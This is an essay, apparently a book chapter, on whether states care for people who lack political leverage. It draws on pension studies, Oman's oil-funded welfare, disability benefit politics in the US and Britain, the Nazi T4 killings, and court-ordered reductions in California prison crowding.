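If pensions last because the old and the middle-aged outvote the young, countries without real elections should spend less on them. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin tested this in *Social Security and Democracy* (2002), using data on 90 countries averaged over 1960 to 1990. They measured public pension spending as a share of GDP and rated each country's democracy from 0 to 1. Seventeen countries, including Oman and Tanzania, scored 0 throughout, and 22, including the United States and Japan, scored 1.

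Fully democratic countries spent 3.71 percentage points more of GDP on pensions than fully undemocratic ones, but they were also richer and had a larger share of people over 65. When Mulligan and colleagues held both constant, democracies spent about the same or slightly less. When they also controlled for differences between continents, democracies spent about 0.9 of a percentage point less.

They found the same pattern in the rules. Democracies were no more likely than similar dictatorships to make people retire before they could collect a pension, and were more likely to cap the payroll tax. A cap favours high earners, so it would be an odd choice if poor voters had designed the system. Undemocratic governments, including the Soviet Union under Lenin and Spain under King Alfonso XIII, have also founded pension schemes.

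The finding of no difference comes from a comparison that holds income and age constant. If democracy itself makes countries richer or helps people live longer, that comparison removes part of its effect. The data also leave out military pensions, which may be larger under dictators, so complete figures could favour dictatorships even more.

Mulligan and colleagues also raise the possibility that dictators may copy the pensions of democracies so that their subjects have less to gain from a revolution. If so, the similarity between dictatorships' and democracies' pensions would partly reflect the power of voters in other countries. The data show little sign that governments imitate their neighbours, since countries on the same continent were not especially alike after allowing for income and age. However, a dictator could also copy a democracy far away.

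In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2003), the same researchers, Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, extended the comparison to 142 countries and more kinds of policy. They found that democracy had no significant effect on spending on pensions, education or other social programmes, but they did find large differences between democracies and nondemocracies in how governments treat opponents. Democracies were less likely to torture or execute people and censored them less. They also spent about 3.4 percentage points of GDP less on the military.

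They conclude that interest groups can press their demands under any regime, and that dictators stand out mainly for their efforts to stop anyone from replacing them. On this view, people without a vote can still have leverage over budgets, but they lack protection from violence, which is a serious gap in their treatment even if they receive their pensions on time.

These results are hard to reconcile with evidence from Brazil, where voting machines that helped poor people cast valid ballots raised state health spending by about a third. This may be partly because national totals don't show who gets the money.

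In *The Autocratic Welfare State*, Knutsen and Rasmussen (2017) use data on 140 countries going back to the 1880s to study who gets old-age pensions. They find that autocracies are no less likely than democracies to have pensions, but that autocratic pensions cover fewer people. They regard these pensions as club goods, which rulers aim at the groups whose support they most need.

Pensions have an advantage over cash as a way to keep a dictator's supporters loyal. An army officer or a civil servant has little reason to believe a dictator who promises to reward him in 20 years. A pension law makes the promise more believable and gives him a reason to want the regime to last until he retires. Knutsen and Rasmussen found that autocracies with pension programmes were less likely to break down, which is consistent with this explanation.

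Grünewald (2021), in *From Benefits and Beneficiaries*, found a similar difference in countries' first pension laws. Democracies gave significantly more people a legal right to a pension, while non-democracies paid pensions that were larger relative to wages. She had predicted both results on the grounds that a ruler with a small winning coalition, who needs few supporters, can concentrate on economically powerful groups such as industrial workers and can afford generous pensions for them.

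Countries with equal pension budgets can therefore treat old people very differently. Suppose two countries each have 100 old people and spend the equivalent of 24 average wages on their pensions. The first gives 80 people 30 percent of the average wage each, and the second gives 40 people 60 percent. Mulligan and colleagues' main measure would be the same for both, although 60 old people get nothing in the second country and only 20 in the first.

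Coalition size doesn't explain everything in Grünewald's data. African autocracies that had been French colonies gave unusually many people a legal right to a pension, which seems to reflect inherited French law more than anyone's leverage. Long-established democracies covered more people than new ones, even though governments in both needed to win elections. A legal right to a pension may also be of little use to an old farmer who lives far from the nearest government office.

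These studies suggest that old people's votes are not the only reason rulers provide pensions. They fit the broader dependence thesis fairly well, because undemocratic governments seem to pay the people they need and leave out many others.

### Oil states that spend on their people

The rulers of rentier states can do without most people's work, taxes and votes. Formal models of these states usually predict that rulers will neglect their people, partly because they may fear an educated population. An older tradition, based mainly on the Middle East, predicts that rulers will spend generously on them, because oil money can buy political peace. Desai (2009), for example, describes how oil-funded welfare has given Middle Eastern governments considerable freedom from pressure to liberalise.

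Regimes that need few supporters differ in how well they serve their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's small circle kept the money.

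Oman at first looked much like the second kind. After the discovery of oil in the mid-1960s, Sultan Said refused to share the proceeds. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent of spending to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He thought schooling bred rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

An insurgency began anyway in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965 and turned openly Marxist in 1968, aiming to take over the whole country. Its fighters complained above all that Oman remained poor while its oil income grew. A second movement began to organize young people in the north in 1969. In July 1970, after it attacked the army there, the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew his father with British support.

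Government spending more than doubled by 1971. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. British diplomats, who had no obvious reason to flatter Qaboos, reported that he believed rapid development was essential to the country's stability. He also kept spending heavily on the army, which still received 45 percent of a much larger budget in 1975, and the rebels had been defeated by 1976.

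This is good evidence that fear influenced Qaboos, but fear alone can't explain the change. His father, Said, had faced the same rebellion for five years and built almost nothing. A ruler responds to a threat by building schools only if he believes they will reduce it, and Said believed they would increase it. Years before the coup, Qaboos had complained in private that his father ignored the people's demands, so he may have cared about the people as well. Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that British advisers and the rivalry within the royal family make Oman unusual.

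They therefore tested the argument worldwide. They used independent country ratings to identify when an organised mass movement had begun to pose a substantial threat to a government, and whether the movement wanted to take power or secede. For each threatened country, they estimated how schooling and health would have developed without the threat, using countries that faced no such threat and had previously developed similarly.

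Oil-rich states that faced a movement trying to take over the government improved the most. Over the next 15 years, their secondary school enrolment was an estimated 15 percentage points higher than it would have been without the threat, and access to health care and education became more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed, and the improvement in equal access to education didn't appear in every version of the analysis.

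Other threats brought no consistent benefit. Separatists want to leave, so a government can't easily win them over with better clinics, and it may withdraw services from their region as punishment. Governments without oil often lacked the money to respond with welfare even when they had reason to. When Eibl and Hertog split the movements by ideology, the effect appeared for left-wing movements but not for the small mixed group of religious and right-wing ones.

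Threatened governments of every type also became more repressive. Oil let rulers pay for both soldiers and schools. The study shows that a threat can make an oil state more generous, but it doesn't test whether oil states without a threat treat people worse than similar states without oil.

### Whether fear can replace need

Oman contradicts the narrow version of the dependence thesis, in which states look after people whose work and taxes they need. It supports the broader version, in which leverage includes the ability to harm the state. Eibl and Hertog specified which threats should matter and used ratings that did not depend on how well the government treated anyone, so they were not finding hidden leverage afterwards to save the thesis.

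Fear protects people less than need does, though, because a ruler can solve his problem with rebels by crushing them, but loses something if he harms workers he needs. Fear leads to schools and clinics only if repression looks risky or insufficient and the ruler has money to spare. It also does little directly for people who can't rebel. Omani children got schools because the rebels, and the young men who might join them, had made poverty and neglect politically dangerous. The children benefited from other people's leverage, as American children did when their mothers gained the vote.

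Norwegians had won much of their social protection long before the country found oil, so Norway is not a clear example of an oil state that treats its people very well without any threat of revolution. Rasmussen and Knutsen, in *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, use party documents and parliamentary records to show that Norway's elites feared a revolution after the Russian one of 1917. The Labour Party joined the Communist International in 1919. The next year, the Conservative prime minister said that people expected "the hardest of civil wars" and named who should succeed him if a coup removed the government.

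Parliament rejected an eight-hour working day before the war but passed one in 1919. That year it also made the electoral system fairer to socialists, and in 1923 it passed an old-age pension law. The employers' leader admitted that his federation would once have fought the shorter day by every means it had. Once the danger passed, politicians dropped the proposals they hadn't yet enacted, which is hard to explain if they had simply come to believe in reform.

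Rasmussen and Knutsen found a similar pattern abroad. Countries where the Communist International had invited local parties or unions to join, or where workers and soldiers had formed revolutionary councils, cut working hours by more than other countries did in the following years. The differences were still visible at the end of the Cold War. Their best explanation is that the new Communist parties sustained the threat of revolution.

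Norwegians already had votes, strong unions and an established welfare state when oil money arrived, and their government kept taxing their wages. Oil made the state less dependent on them, but they could still remove a government. Norway therefore shows that a country can receive a great deal of oil money without neglecting its people if they already have political leverage. Norwegians never lost that leverage, so their case doesn't show what would happen if they did.

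Oman comes closer to such a test. Its left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, and the government has kept providing generous services for more than 40 years, well over a generation. Eibl and Hertog attribute this partly to the danger of cutting benefits people already have, since a cut gives opponents something to organise around. This may well be right, and Omani citizens could presumably still riot. But habit, a sense of obligation, or a sultan who wanted his people to be healthy would produce the same record, and the diplomatic reports on the sultan's motives date from when he was still fighting the rebels.

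## Disability support: public attitudes, family ties and a state that killed

Neither voting power nor past work explains state support for every disabled person, though either may explain pensions. Someone born with a severe intellectual disability may never have contributed to any scheme, and in the United States disabled adults vote less often than others their age. Voters also have less reason to support disability benefits as insurance for themselves, because few expect to become severely disabled.

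But the group is very mixed. Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main benefit for disabled adults in England and Wales, goes to people in and out of work, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026). Many disabled people worked for decades before they fell ill. Those who have never had leverage are a minority, and surveys and budgets rarely separate them from the rest.

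### Whom the public wants to help

In 2000 the sociologist Wim van Oorschot described how people judge whether a group deserves help, and researchers now usually list five criteria: whether its members are to blame for their situation, seem grateful, have contributed or are trying to, and resemble the person judging, and how badly they need help. A retired bus driver does well on nearly all five. A child with a profound disability does as well as anyone on blame and need, but she has contributed nothing and may be unable to express thanks.

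*Making the difference in social Europe* (van Oorschot, 2006) used the 1999/2000 European Values Study to compare attitudes to four groups. Europeans put old people first and sick and disabled people next, with unemployed people well behind and immigrants last. Richard Coughlin had found much the same order in 1980, with poor families with children falling between disabled and unemployed people. In 2017 Tijs Laenen and Bart Meuleman questioned whether the order holds everywhere, although old people usually ranked first in their work too.

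Leverage could explain part of this ranking, since old people vote in large numbers and many immigrants can't vote at all. It is harder to explain the middle of the ranking that way, because the public would rather help severely disabled people than unemployed people. Most unemployed people can vote, and employers will want many of them back within a year, while severely disabled people may have much less leverage.

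*Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (LSE, 2014) describes an experiment by Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen that tested how much these judgements depend on national culture. They asked Danes and Americans whether the rules for getting social welfare should be tighter. Some people read only about a man on welfare. Others read that he had always worked until an injury and was keen to return, or that he was healthy, had never had a regular job and didn't want one. With no details, Americans were more opposed to welfare than Danes. With either description, the difference practically disappeared.

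So Danes and Americans seem to apply the same rule but make different guesses about the typical claimant. If that's right, Danish generosity depends partly on a belief about how hard claimants try, and a run of newspaper stories about fraud could make Danes less generous without changing their values.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the rule is a form of care or reciprocity, because the injured man has already contributed and wants to do so again. Petersen and others trace the rule to a mental habit of detecting cheats, which probably evolved in hunter-gatherer bands, where an injured hunter could recover and return the favour.

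But the rule people now apply rewards willingness, whereas leverage depends on ability. Most people would help a paralysed man who would love to work and resent a strong man who refuses to. An institution that cared only about leverage would give more attention to the strong man, because it could use his labour. Under strict reciprocity, the paralysed man would get nothing if he could never repay, and under pure care, each man would get help according to need. What most people do looks like care with a condition attached, and someone who can't work at all meets that condition more easily than someone who might be able to. The condition may well have begun as a way of choosing partners who would repay, but it now also protects people who never will.

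*The Deserving and the Undeserving* (Fink, 2023) discusses the view that voters use deservingness as a mental shortcut when they know little about a policy. A voter who relies on this shortcut can easily mistake a person with chronic pain or depression for a healthy man who doesn't want a job, so it matters how visible a disability is.

The effect of such attitudes on budgets is much less clear. People in poorer countries, and in countries with less trust, distinguish more sharply between groups, but the sharpness of the distinction has no relationship with a country's total welfare spending, according to van Oorschot (2016), the Hungarian translation of the 2006 study. This suggests that opinion surveys can't predict how much a country spends on welfare, though attitudes could still affect how the money is divided. Two countries could spend the same amount while one gave most of it to the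 old and the other divided it evenly.

### Senators with disabled relatives

A few committed lawmakers can matter more than the average voter. Several of the people behind the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 had disabled relatives. The Act bans discrimination against disabled people and requires employers to make reasonable accommodations.

Senator Lowell Weicker, who introduced the first version of the Americans with Disabilities Act in April 1988, had a son with Down syndrome. At a hearing on the bill, he said he had just learned that another of his children had a learning disability, according to the ADA Chronicles. When Weicker lost his seat, Tom Harkin of Iowa took over the bill. Harkin's brother Frank was deaf, and in July 1990 Harkin became the first person to debate a bill in sign language on the Senate floor, according to New Mobility. He later said in a speech that his brother's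 deafness had spurred him to change the law (French 1998, in *Breaking Down the Barriers*).

Senators from both parties had family ties to disability. Corada's *Building Support for S. 933* records that Orrin Hatch, like Harkin and Edward Kennedy, had experience of disability in his family. Hatch was the senior Republican on the committee that handled the bill, and its other Republicans usually followed him on disability.

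A list of sponsors with disabled relatives is weaker evidence than it looks, because disability is so common. Campaigners counted 43 million disabled Americans at the time, about 17 percent of the population. If each of a senator's five closest relatives had a 17 percent chance of being disabled, about 60 of the 100 senators would have had at least one disabled relative. Some opponents of the bill must have had disabled relatives too. The 43 million included many people with milder conditions, so ties as close as Weicker's were rarer, but a proper test would still compare support for the bill among lawmakers with and without such ties.

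The economist Ebonya Washington found in 2008 that, among members of Congress with the same number of children, those with more daughters voted more liberally on women's issues. The sex of a child is close to random, so the daughters probably caused the difference. Down syndrome and deafness from birth are also largely a matter of luck, and it would be surprising if having a child with either did not affect a legislator's votes on disability.

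The same luck brings disability into the families of senators and millionaires, whereas a senator is much less likely to have a brother in prison or a sister seeking asylum. Disabled people therefore have more leverage through others than most groups with equally little power of their own. Harkin's law had to cover more people than Frank, so disabled people with no senator in the family also benefited.

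Disabled people also pressed for the Act themselves. In 1977, protesters had occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks to force the government to carry out an earlier disability law. Patrisha Wright, a lobbyist for a disability rights organisation, worked with Harkin and Kennedy to rewrite the 1988 bill, according to *Moments in Disability History 29*. Disabled people wrote to their representatives, and ten disabled witnesses spoke at the hearing where Weicker described his children.

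In the summer of 1989, the groups refused to compromise beyond the changes they had already accepted. According to ACL, the final agreement gave them broad coverage of businesses open to the public, but limited remedies to those in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and exempted very small buildings from having to install a lift. This looks like a bargain in which both sides had leverage, since people without any don't usually win concessions from a president's staff.

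The best-known protest came later, on 12 March 1990, when dozens of people left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the Capitol. Police arrested about a hundred protesters inside the building the next day. The Senate had already passed the bill by 76 votes to 8, as disability groups pointed out in a February advertisement in The Washington Post, *A Message to Congress from Representatives of 43 Million Americans with Disabilities* (1990). The crawl therefore can't explain that vote, though it may have led the House of Representatives to act sooner.

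Supporters also promised that the Act would bring an economic return. "We can be productive, if you will give us that right," Congressman Tony Coelho, who had epilepsy, told senators, according to Corada's *Senate Hearings and the Quest for Bipartisanship*. That promise offers little to people who could not work under any rules, and the Act gives them access to buildings and services but not an income or a carer. Employers and businesses pay for much of what the Act requires, which also made it easier for a finance minister to accept than a new benefit would have been.

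### Three British retreats

Benefits cost governments money every year, so attempts to cut them are a better test. Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, backed down over benefits for three groups in quick succession. The dates and costs come mainly from the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025).

| Benefit | The cut | The retreat | Yearly cost of the retreat by 2029-30 |
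| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter fuel payment | July 2024: only pensioners on pension credit, a benefit for those on low incomes, keep it | June 2025: it returns for pensioners with taxable incomes up to £35,000 | £1.7 billion, before £0.5 billion recovered in tax |
| PIP | March 2025: the government plans a stricter test from November 2026 | July 2025: the government drops the plan and orders a review | £3.9 billion |
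| Universal credit for families | An earlier government's two-child limit, for children born from April 2017, stays in force | November 2025: the government announces its end, from April 2026 | £3.0 billion |

Votes are the simplest explanation for the retreat on winter fuel. Labour's poll ratings collapsed and it did badly in the May 2025 local elections. Elledge (2025), in *The pensioners who decide government policy*, quotes an unnamed cabinet minister's fear that the policy "will lose us the next election". Elledge also considers whether voters might protect the old because of an outdated belief that most of them are poor, because they can't go back to work, or because it is easy to imagine being their age. He suspects these explanations are needlessly complicated. But they may be why the cut angered people who weren't pensioners, and the government might have had less to fear without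 that anger.

The winter fuel payment is only £200 per household, or £300 if someone is 80 or over, according to UK Parliament's *Winter Fuel Payment* (2026). Ending the two-child limit is worth much more, an average of £5,310 a year to each of 560,000 families by 2029-30. Labour gave way on the winter fuel payment five months before it gave way on the two-child limit.

In May 2025, Elledge reported that ministers expected to withstand any outcry over disability cuts. Someone relying on a theory based on votes alone would have expected the same, but ministers were wrong. More than 120 Labour MPs, over a quarter of the party's total, signed an amendment to block the bill. That was enough to defeat it if the opposition parties joined them. The government announced its retreat on PIP 90 minutes before the vote on 1 July, and 49 Labour MPs still voted against the bill (Self 2026, *How Keir Starmer's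 2025 welfare rebels responded to the Milburn review*). The package was meant to save £5 billion a year, but The Independent reported that it ended as a small increase in spending.

The prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave in because he needed his MPs' support, so disabled claimants benefited from leverage that others held. The MPs' reasons for using that leverage are harder to establish. Some had many claimants among their voters, but Vicky Foxcroft resigned from a government post over the bill, probably because she believed in the cause. Norms and care explain at least part of the rebellion.

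Under the cuts that survived, new claimants will get less, but the government protected the combined value of universal credit and its health supplement for existing claimants. If the main pressure had come from voters worried about their own future need, the government would more likely have protected new claimants instead, because a healthy voter who has an accident next year will be a new claimant and gains nothing from a promise to people already on the benefit. Existing claimants knew what they stood to lose and could write to their MPs about it. The public may also think it's worse to take money away from a sick person than never to offer it.

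Poor children seemed to have the weakest position of the three groups. In the spring of 2025, government spokespeople repeatedly said the government would not reconsider the two-child limit. In November the government ended it, although money was tight enough that the same Budget raised taxes by £26 billion a year by 2029-30. The law received royal assent on 18 March 2026, and the government expects 450,000 fewer children in poverty by the end of the decade, according to its press release, *Two child limit scrapped* (2026).

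The reasons given in Parliament mixed care for children with their expected leverage. In the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 23rd February 2026* (2026), the case for the bill included helping children to live better lives and the cost to the country of "so much wasted talent and potential". A minister who wanted to help children for their own sake might still talk about talent to win over voters who didn't. Outside government, Resolution Foundation's *Fiscal repair and cost of living relief* argued from fairness that poor children should not be made to pay for the old and ill. The children had no way to press that argument themselves.

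The three retreats came in the same order as Coughlin's 1980 ranking, with old people first, then disabled people, then poor families with children. This is weak evidence for the power of public opinion, because three events would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and voting power predicts roughly the same order.

Later decisions showed that even pensioners were not safe from cuts. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in 2026, plans to weaken the "triple lock" from April 2030 (Self, 2026, *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030*). The lock raises the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. But the change won't come before the next election, and the savings will help to fund a National Care Service that ends care charges for older people. The government is asking pensioners to swap one benefit for another, as one would expect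 if it still feared them.

In November 2026, a review led by the former health secretary Alan Milburn argued for large cuts to disabled young people's benefits to pay for help with finding work. Most Labour backbenchers appeared to accept the argument, according to Disability News Service's *Most Labour MPs appear to accept Milburn's arguments for huge cuts* (2026). By Self's count, 128 Labour MPs had signed the 2025 amendment or voted against the bill. Twenty-one of them now hold posts in Burnham's government or assist its ministers. People in those jobs normally have to support the government or resign, so disabled people can lose the leverage they had through MPs who are promoted.

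The review of PIP, led by the minister Stephen Timms and co-written with disabled people, reported a week after Milburn's. The government immediately accepted a faster route to the benefit for people with severe, well-documented conditions and fewer repeat assessments for people who are unlikely to improve. It left the wider recommendations for later, and Disability News Service's *Timms Review opens door to government cuts* (2026) warned that they leave room for savings. So far, the most secure claimants are those whom nobody expects to work, which fits deservingness very well and is the opposite of what dependence predicts. Ministers had not decided on the larger cuts by early December, so it is still unclear how the young people will be treated.

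### When a government rejected the norm

Nazi Germany treated inability to work as a reason to kill. Under a programme called Aktion T4, it murdered around 70,000 patients from institutions in 1940 and 1941.

The ideas behind the Nazi killing of disabled people were older than the regime. *Kallmann Syndrome* recounts that in 1920 the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche and the lawyer Karl Binding published a book in favour of destroying lives "not worth living". Democratic governments had already begun to cut spending on psychiatric hospitals in the 1920s and early 1930s. The Nazis cut it further from 1933, and patients whom doctors considered incurable or unfit to work suffered most, according to Consider the Source NY's *Nazi Euthanasia Program*. Directors of institutions, whom norms should have restrained, proposed their own ways to save money on food without waiting for orders.

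Institutions filled in a registration form for each of more than 200,000 patients. *The registration form procedure*, an account from the T4 memorial in Berlin, describes how three doctors, mostly successful psychiatrists, read copies of each form. Without having to meet the patient, they marked it with a red plus for death or a blue minus for survival. If they disagreed, the programme's medical head decided.

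The form asked for a detailed description of the patient's work, according to GHDI, a collection of German historical documents. Hohendorf (2002) set out to study 3,000 victims' files, partly to find out how far the killers had acted on theories of heredity and how far on economic grounds. The memorial's *Exclusion of adults* shows fairly clearly that work performance was decisive and that whether an illness was hereditary made no difference in practice. Patients who worked productively and independently had the best chance of survival. Those who could only weave mats or glue bags were in great danger, as were the bedridden and the restless. Most victims were women, mainly because the institutions rated their work below men's.

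The programme's statisticians calculated that the killings would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years, or roughly 3.50 Reichsmarks per victim per day.

This case fits the dependence thesis more closely than any other, because the state decided which patients to kill by whether it could use them. But the patients who survived, like enslaved workers on a plantation, were useful and still had almost no leverage. A man who dug potatoes for his asylum could hardly go on strike. Usefulness also protected only people the regime was willing to use, and the programme killed Jewish patients whether or not they could work.

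The thesis also fails to explain why very few European governments killed patients who would never work, when all of them could have saved money by doing so. Germany had both a ruling ideology that valued people by their contribution to the nation and a dictatorship that could silence anyone who objected. In other countries, norms, laws or ordinary care prevented deliberate killing but did not always keep patients alive. Historians estimate that about 45,000 psychiatric patients died of hunger and related illnesses in France under German occupation. No one had ordered their deaths, but food was short, and they got too little because they could neither earn more nor complain.

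By September 1940 many people in Vienna knew that patients were dying in suspicious circumstances, and some protested in public. Two months later the Nazi Party's newspaper felt obliged to deny rumours of poisonings and gas chambers, according to *Response to 'Non-complicit'*. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon. He appealed to divine law, but he also gave people with leverage a selfish reason to defend patients who had none. He warned that if the state could kill the unproductive, nobody would be safe in old age and soldiers who came home crippled would be next.

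Hitler halted the gassings on 24 August 1941. Protest probably played a part, because the regime was fighting a war and needed the loyalty of Catholics and soldiers' families. He may also have halted them because the organisers had by then killed about as many people as they had originally planned to.

Within months the killing resumed in greater secrecy, as hospital staff starved patients or gave them lethal drugs. The separate murder of disabled children had never stopped. At Spiegelgrund, a children's institution in Vienna, deaths rose from 30 by late June 1941 to 71 by late October. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide* puts the total at about 275,000 disabled victims, the figure reported at the Nuremberg trials. If that's roughly right, the gassings that Hitler halted killed only about a quarter of them.

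The protesters had enough leverage to make the regime hide the killings, but not enough to stop them. Relatives and clergy could object to buses and smoking chimneys, but they found it much harder to object to a death certificate that gave pneumonia as the cause. A patient whom nobody visited was easier to kill quietly. The organisers seem to have understood the danger from families, because the registration form also asked whether a patient had regular visitors.

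Relatives did not always want to protect disabled family members. Shortly before the war, a father wrote to Hitler to ask that his severely disabled son be killed. Any leverage the boy had through others would have depended on his father. Hitler agreed to the request, and the boy's murder became a precedent for the killing of thousands of other children.

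## Case histories of prisoners, enslaved people and foreigners who received protection

American courts made an effort to protect convicted criminals, the Royal Navy to protect Africans on nineteenth-century slave ships, and a US aid programme to protect people with HIV in rural Tanzania. These groups have had far fewer relatives in power than disabled people have, and hardly any of the people who decided how to treat them expected to end up in their position. The rival explanations predict different things about these cases.

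| Explanation | Prisoners | People on foreign slave ships | HIV patients abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence | Enough care to prevent riots | No help unless Britain profits | Aid that goes to useful allies |
| Insurance motive | Very little | None | None |
| Legitimacy | Officials obey unpopular rulings | Rulers act when inaction would cost them public consent | Little, since few voters follow the programme |
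| Ideology | Protection for as long as judges hold the doctrine | A campaign that continues at a loss | Aid to the sickest countries, on the donors' moral terms |
| Elite altruism | Depends on the judges | Depends on ministers | Depends on the president |

### Courts and unpopular minorities

In *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on shipping filled milk (skimmed milk with added vegetable oil) across state lines. The justices thought judges should usually accept such economic laws, since people who dislike them can try to elect a legislature that will repeal them. In the fourth footnote, Justice Harlan Stone suggested that "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities" might stop the political process from protecting those minorities, in which case judges should examine laws aimed at them more closely.

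A minority is discrete if outsiders can easily tell who belongs to it, and insular if its members live largely apart from everyone else. Prejudice can keep other groups from forming alliances with such a minority, so it loses one vote after another. Mukand and Rodrik's bargain between rich and poor similarly leaves out minorities because they have nothing to offer. In *Is Carolene Products Obsolete?*, Strauss (2010) describes the *Carolene Products* footnote as an attractive theory in which judges correct defects in democracy and otherwise defer to elected politicians, though he thinks its critics have made telling points.

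One critic, Ackerman (1985), argued that discrete and insular groups often have more political power than scattered or hidden ones. Their members know each other, live close together and can vote as a bloc, whereas poor people are spread across the country and many gay people at the time kept their sexuality secret. Prisoners are an exception, because they are about as discrete and insular as a group can be, but most American states don't let them vote.

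Prisoners' right to medical care comes from the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments, not from the footnote. Since 1976, the Supreme Court has interpreted that ban as forbidding deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs. The reasoning is still much like the footnote's, because a legislator gains few votes by paying for a murderer's heart surgery.

### California's prisons

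In the 2000s, California kept about 156,000 people in prisons designed for half that number, according to the case summary *Brown, Governor of California, et al. v. Plata et al*. Prisoners brought two class actions, one in 1990 over the treatment of mental illness and one in 2001 over medical care in general. Officials reviewing deaths in 2006 classed 66 of them as preventable or possibly preventable, about one every five or six days. KQED's *Supreme Court's Prison Ruling* reproduces a photograph, included in the Court's opinion, of the cages in which prisons confined some mentally ill people. The cages were about the size of a telephone booth and had no toilets.

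Years of orders to improve care achieved too little, so in 2009 a panel of three federal judges ordered California to reduce prison crowding to 137.5 percent of capacity. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2011 by five votes to four. The order could require a reduction of up to 46,000 prisoners, according to the edited opinion from OUP (2013). It let the state choose how to comply, according to UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. California could build prisons, send people to other states or release some early.

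California mostly sent people convicted of less serious crimes to county jails instead of state prisons, a programme known as realignment. ESCR-Net's *Brown v. Plata* reports that the state allocated $5 billion to it and that up to 30,000 prisoners could move over three years. Some of them went to jails that were also crowded. But the economists Magnus Lofstrom and Steven Raphael found that jails gained only about one person for every three who left the prisons, so most of the fall in the prison population was a fall in the total number of people incarcerated.

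Taxpayers paid, though they had little reason to expect that they would ever need the same protection. The prisoners had some leverage through the guards' union, which joined the case on their side because crowding also endangered its members. California also had a large budget deficit in 2011, which gave it a financial reason to imprison fewer people. Neither pressure had been enough to fix the problem in the previous twenty years.

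In January 2013 Governor Jerry Brown declared California's prison crisis over and asked the judges to lift the limit on the number of prisoners. They refused and threatened to hold him in contempt. The state appealed and lost, but it obtained more time and met the limit in early 2015, 25 years after the first lawsuit.

### Why politicians obey judges

Judges have no army or budget of their own, but a politician who wants to keep his legitimacy has a reason to obey even their expensive and unpopular rulings. A governor's authority comes from the same constitution as the judges', so if he openly defied them, police officers, taxpayers and civil servants might wonder why they should obey him. On this account, prisoners benefit from the leverage of everyone whose willing cooperation the governor needs.

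Parties may instead protect courts out of self-interest, as insurance against losing office. Suppose a governing party could gain 10 by ignoring the courts, but would lose 30 if its opponents later took power with no courts to restrain them. If it has an even chance of losing the next election, the expected loss is 15, so it obeys the courts. If its chance of losing is only one in ten, the expected loss is 3, so it ignores them. This predicts that courts will be weakest where one party expects to govern for a long time. Hungary fits this pattern. Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and within months cut the constitutional court's powers over tax and budget laws.

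Under the insurance theory, courts protect prisoners only as a side effect. Politicians want courts strong enough to protect politicians, and such courts may also protect a prisoner with untreated cancer. Prisoners lose that benefit if politicians can shut them out while keeping the courts for themselves. Congress did much of that with the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which made it harder for prisoners to sue and for judges to order reductions in crowding, but did not affect anyone else's access to the courts. Margo Schlanger, in *Inmate Litigation* (2003), found that prisoners filed 43 percent fewer federal cases in 2001 than in 1995, even though the number of people in prisons and jails had grown by 23 percent, so filings per prisoner fell by more than half.

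California's obedience is weak evidence for choosing between the two theories. Democrats dominated the state and had little fear of losing it, which should have weakened the insurance motive. But the court was federal, and the national parties that might have to enforce its orders regularly alternated in power.

The segregated South is a better comparison. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled against separate schools for Black and white children. Southern states had been under one-party rule for decades, and their leaders openly defied the ruling, as the insurance theory predicts. Many white southerners also denied the Court's right to make it, so an explanation based on legitimacy also predicts defiance. President Eisenhower privately doubted the decision, but in 1957 he sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce an order admitting nine Black pupils to a high school. He told the country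 that mobs must not override the courts and that the episode was damaging America's standing abroad. He seems to have acted more from concern for the government's authority than from fear of what Democrats would do without judges to stop them, though he may have felt both.

Even with the army's help, the ruling changed little on its own. Gerald Rosenberg, in *The Hollow Hope* (1991), reports that ten years after the ruling only 1.2 percent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. By 1972-73 the figure had reached 91 percent. In between, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and threatened to withhold federal money from segregated schools.

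Courts also rarely resist a lasting national majority for long. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1957 that the dominant views on the Supreme Court never differ for long from those dominant among lawmakers. The main reason is appointments. A new justice had joined the Court about every 22 months on average, so a party that held the presidency and the Senate for a decade could expect to choose five of the nine justices.

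The Court also often failed the minorities described in Stone's footnote. In 1940 it ruled by eight votes to one that schools could expel Jehovah's Witnesses who refused to salute the flag. Stone was the only dissenter. The Court reversed itself three years later. In 1944, during the war with Japan, it upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast by six votes to three. They were plainly a discrete and insular minority, but Stone, by then chief justice, voted with the majority.

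Judges therefore seem best able to help unpopular people when the majority is divided or isn't paying much attention. The judges who limited crowding in California's prisons were only slightly ahead of the public. In 2014, while the state was still working towards that limit, about 60 percent of its voters approved shorter sentences for some drug and theft offences.

### Sixty years against the slave trade

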